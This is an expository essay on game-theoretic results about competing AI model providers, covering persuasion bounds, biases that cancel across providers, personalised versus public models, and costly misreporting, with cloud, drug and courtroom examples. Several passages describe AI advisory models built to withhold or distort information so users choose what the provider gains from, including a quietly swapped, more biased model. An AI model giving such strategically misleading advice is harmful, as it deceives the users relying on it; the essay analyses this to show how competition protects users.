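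The seller can guarantee itself an average of 5.1 cloud decisions out of ten. Its model draws a fictitious set of ten answers using the same odds, then shows the firm both the real set and the fictitious one without saying which is real. If either set has "cloud" for a workload, the odds that the cloud is right are at least even, so the firm chooses it. This happens for 51% of workloads. The seller's best rule must produce at least as many cloud decisions, which leaves the firm with at most 7.9 correct answers on average.

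In general, Yachbes and Tardos prove that the seller's best rule closes at most half the gap between the user's score without advice and a perfect score. Guessing already gets half the answers right, so the user scores at most 3/2 of what it would have scored alone. If the questions are unrelated, the user gains nothing, because the seller can apply the rule from the single-workload example to each question separately. When the answers are correlated, information about one question also changes what the user believes about the others, so the seller has less control. The largest gain they construct is about 26%, in an example with six questions where the user scores 39/31 of its original score.

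### What a rival changes

Suppose a server seller, which gains whenever the firm chooses to run its own servers, also releases a model. The firm tests both models and uses whichever gives more correct answers.

If the chosen model sometimes says "cloud" wrongly, the server seller can release a copy without those mistakes. The firm will switch to it, and fewer workloads will go to the cloud. If the chosen model sometimes says "own servers" wrongly, the cloud seller can do the same. One of the sellers can therefore gain from a change unless the chosen model is always right, so the firm learns the truth in every equilibrium. In the previous section's zero-sum argument, two debaters with equally opposed aims told an uninformed judge nothing. The result is different here because the sellers compete over rules that the firm can compare before it asks its question.

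Competition doesn't always work this well. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) identified conditions under which competing advisors reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Full disclosure is an equilibrium whenever two or more advisors can disclose everything, because no advisor can hide what another reveals. But there may be worse equilibria, so a guarantee for the user has to hold in every equilibrium.

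### When biases cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, found that such a guarantee holds if some weighted average of the providers' payoffs is close to the user's payoff, even if no single provider is close to aligned.

Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and let U₁ to U_k be the payoffs of k providers, all between 0 and 1. The condition is that there are non-negative weights w₁ to w_k that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

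|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The number ε measures how far the market as a whole is from alignment. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

The main example is a doctor who consults AI systems made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to do well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Suppose a company gains an extra 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its drug. The payoffs for one patient might look like this.

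| Drug | Benefit to patient | Maker of A | Maker of B | Maker of C | Makers' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Each maker prefers its own drug, but their average payoff is always the patient's benefit plus 0.1, so the condition holds exactly, with ε = 0. If the maker of C had no AI system, the other two makers' average payoff would be biased towards A and B over C by 0.15, and ε would be 0.075.

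Opposing biases in the cloud example also cancel. With biases of 0.1 and −0.1, the average of the two advisors' payoffs is −(a − s)² − 0.01, which is the firm's payoff minus a constant. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The firm still learned the truth from the cloud seller and server seller who care only about the sale, even though they don't meet the condition, since no average of their payoffs depends on which choice is right.

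### Why a provider would break ranks

Suppose the doctor is prescribing B to patients like the one in the table because none of the AI systems reveals that A is better. If any one maker released the model that a perfectly aligned provider would release, the doctor would use it and switch to A. The maker of B would lose 0.2, but the maker of A would gain 0.4 and the maker of C would gain 0.1, so both of them would want to release that model.

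The general argument works the same way. In equilibrium, every provider does at least as well as it would by switching to the aligned model, so the same holds for the weighted average of their payoffs. Since that average is within ε of the user's payoff (apart from the constant), the user can't be more than 2ε worse off than with an aligned provider.

This argument needs the outcome to be the same whichever provider switches. Collina and colleagues prove three theorems, which ensure this in different ways.

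| What the user does | Further assumption | Guarantee in every equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consults every model and makes the best use of the answers | An aligned model could lead the user to the best action | At most 2ε below the payoff with an aligned provider |
| Reports honest estimates to every model, then usually chooses the action that looks best | The user's information and the models' information are substitutes | At most 2ε below the best possible payoff, minus some further errors |
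| Tests every model and then uses only the best one | None | At most 2ε below the payoff with an aligned provider |

In the second theorem, the user picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × its expected payoff), so a larger λ makes mistakes rarer. Choosing this way lowers the user's expected payoff, but it also means that small differences in what the user learns cause only small differences in what it does, so it matters little which provider supplied the information. "Substitutes" means, roughly, that the user's own facts add less once it knows the models' facts.

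The additional errors in that theorem shrink very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two possible actions, its formula requires more than 10²³ rounds to keep the loss from random choice, the estimation error and the risk of a failed conversation to 0.1 each. Real conversations might converge much faster than this worst-case bound, but the theorem gives no practical assurance. The third theorem is far more useful because its setting resembles that of a company trying several models before signing with one provider.

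The providers also have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues give an example in which a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose payoffs add up exactly to the judge's own. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each lawyer chooses a rule as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer describes half of the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone, instead of the 2 available with full information.

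### Testing the condition on language models

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted mix of imperfect models matches a target better than any single model does. They gave GPT-4.1 mini a prompt describing an everyday person with common sense and used its scores on 1,000 ethical scenarios to represent the user's preferences. They then reworded the prompt to produce 100 AI personas, each of which scored the same scenarios.

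The best weighted mix of the 100 personas had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single persona. In a similar test on film ratings, where the target was the average rating by real people, the reduction was 71% to 75%. A simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single persona. The results were similar when the personas had different outlooks, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films.

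The ethics test is weak evidence about real providers, because the same model played the user and every persona. A third test compared nine language models' answers to opinion polls with those of individual Americans. Weighted mixes again matched people better than the best single model, and the match generally improved as the researchers added models. But all three tests measured average error, whereas ε is the largest error over all actions and states, so a mix that fits well on average can still have a large ε.

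They also simulated markets of up to six providers in which the user picks the best model. The user's payoff in the worst equilibrium never fell below the theoretical guarantee but sometimes only matched it. Adding a second provider usually helped the user considerably.

### One model for everybody, or one for each user

These results cover a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. Collina, Goel and colleagues extended them to users who want different things in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), and found that it matters whether a provider can give different users different answers.

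Suppose two providers both know which of many system designs is right for two firms. Without advice, both firms do nothing. The first provider gains 1/3 if firm A picks the right design and 2/3 if firm B does nothing. The second provider has the same preferences with the firms reversed.

If each provider has to release one public model, it tells both firms the same thing. A provider gets 2/3 by staying silent but only 1/3 by revealing the design. Silence is therefore an equilibrium in which both firms learn nothing, even though the providers' interests in each firm meet the researchers' weaker alignment condition.

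With personalised models, the first provider can inform firm A and leave firm B uninformed, which would raise the provider's payoff from 2/3 to 1. The second provider can do the reverse. If both do so, both firms are informed and each provider gets only 1/3, so the providers would be better off if neither could personalise. The paper compares this to a known result about prices, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price lose their profits by competing with each other.

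The researchers prove that, under the weaker condition, personalisation ensures that every user does at least as well in every equilibrium, up to small errors, as they would with an aligned provider that knows only what all the relevant providers know. New users with unusual preferences don't weaken this protection for existing users, whereas with public models a single new user can destroy it.

Public models can still protect users under a stronger condition: each relevant provider's payoff must be close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs. In tests on opinion polls, with demographic groups as the users, the fitting error for this condition was 30% to 40% larger. The guarantee also weakens if every provider gives little weight to the same group. With one provider, the factor that multiplies the error ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000. Adding one or two more providers reduced it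 by orders of magnitude. But even with a factor of 7, the guarantee would be empty if the error, ε, were above about 0.07, because 2 × 7 × ε would then cover the whole range of payoffs.

### Does releasing a model bind its maker?

Collina and colleagues treat releasing a model as a commitment to how it answers, because training is expensive and a released model's weights stay fixed. This argument is most convincing for a model that users can download and keep, since a company that hosts its own model can change the model's instructions or replace it with a new version. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that cheap talk may become the better description as AI agents keep more memory and change over time.

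Users who can't verify a rule don't get the protection these theorems guarantee, even if the rule is fixed. Suppose the cloud seller from the first example quietly replaces its model with one that recommends the cloud 70% of the time instead of 60%. The share of cloud recommendations that are right falls from 50% to 43%. To have an 80% chance of noticing this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the firm would need to learn the right answer for about 300 of those recommendations. It might also notice that the model recommends the cloud more often, but only if its mix of workloads hasn't changed.

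The same difficulty affects honest providers. A provider gains by releasing a better model only if users notice that it is better. Collina and colleagues suggest that users can learn a model's rule from its past answers to them and others. This seems reasonable for programming tasks that users can check, but much less so for a forecast of cloud spending five years ahead.

The providers must also reach an equilibrium. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024), Hossain and colleagues showed that even computing one advisor's best response to the others is NP-hard in general. The simulated markets converged when providers took turns improving their rules, but they had only a handful of states and actions.

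### When every provider leans the same way

Biases cancel only if they differ, because if all the payoffs include the same bonus for some action, any weighted average of them includes it too. A similar problem arises in the drug example if the doctor can also prescribe no drug. The makers' average then favours each of the three drugs over no drug by 0.1, so ε is 0.05. With ten makers, ε would be only 0.015, because each maker gains from just one drug in ten. But if every maker gained from every prescription, adding makers wouldn't reduce ε.

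Suppose two providers both gain whenever the firm chooses the cloud, whichever of them advised it. Both can release the model that recommends the cloud 60% of the time. Either could win the firm over with a more accurate model, but the firm would then choose the cloud less often, so neither has a reason to change. The firm does no better than it would without advice.

This example depends on providers caring only about the user's decision, as they do in the theory. A real provider also earns money from being chosen, which gives it a separate reason to offer a better model. Collina and colleagues leave that incentive out, so their analysis may understate how much competition can help users.

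They also consider providers that all try to match the user's preferences but miss at random. The average of many such models will probably be close to those preferences. With 10 actions and 100 states, their formula requires about 530 models for ε to be at most 0.1 with 95% probability. The errors must also be independent, which is doubtful for models that share training data and blind spots.

### Opposed providers that pay to misreport

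Lying may still hurt providers that can't commit, as it does the single advisor in Kartik's model. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* compares one such provider with two that have opposing biases. In the cloud example, the state is the firm's net benefit from moving a workload to the cloud, which may be negative. Each provider sees the state and reports a number, and larger misstatements hurt it more.

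Suppose the state has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A cloud decision is worth the state plus 1 to the cloud seller and the state minus 1 to the server seller, and a misstatement lowers each seller's payoff by the square of its size. In the least informative equilibrium with the cloud seller alone, it reports 0.39 whenever the state is between −0.39 and 0.39, and the firm chooses the cloud. In states below −0.39, the seller doesn't claim 0.39 because the misstatement would lower its payoff by more than the cloud decision would add. The firm makes the wrong choice when the state is between −0.39 and 0, which happens about 15% of the time.

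If the server seller reports too, both sellers tell the truth outside that range. Inside it, each sometimes exaggerates, and the firm follows whichever report is more extreme. The firm now sometimes wrongly chooses its own servers, but it wrongly chooses the cloud less often, and its total expected loss is smaller.

This game also has equilibria in which the firm always makes the right choice. But Vaccari found in *Competition in Signaling* (2021) that these equilibria require the firm's beliefs to jump implausibly after a small change in the reports. They also fail Battaglini's test, which introduces small errors.

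With other payoffs and costs, a second provider helps the firm if lying is costly enough for that provider. It then stops distorting its own answers but still limits how far the first provider can distort. In the example above, this happens if lying costs the server seller at least as much as it costs the cloud seller. Better decisions by the firm can still lower the three parties' combined payoff if the cloud seller gains more from a wrong decision than the other two lose.

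The case for a second provider also depends on which equilibrium the firm would reach with only one. A sufficiently sceptical firm can learn almost everything from a single provider, and would then do better than with two. The paper rules out such outcomes by assuming that a report the provider often uses can't be more persuasive than the reports just below it. This leaves only the least informative equilibrium with one provider, which is the easiest for competition to improve on.
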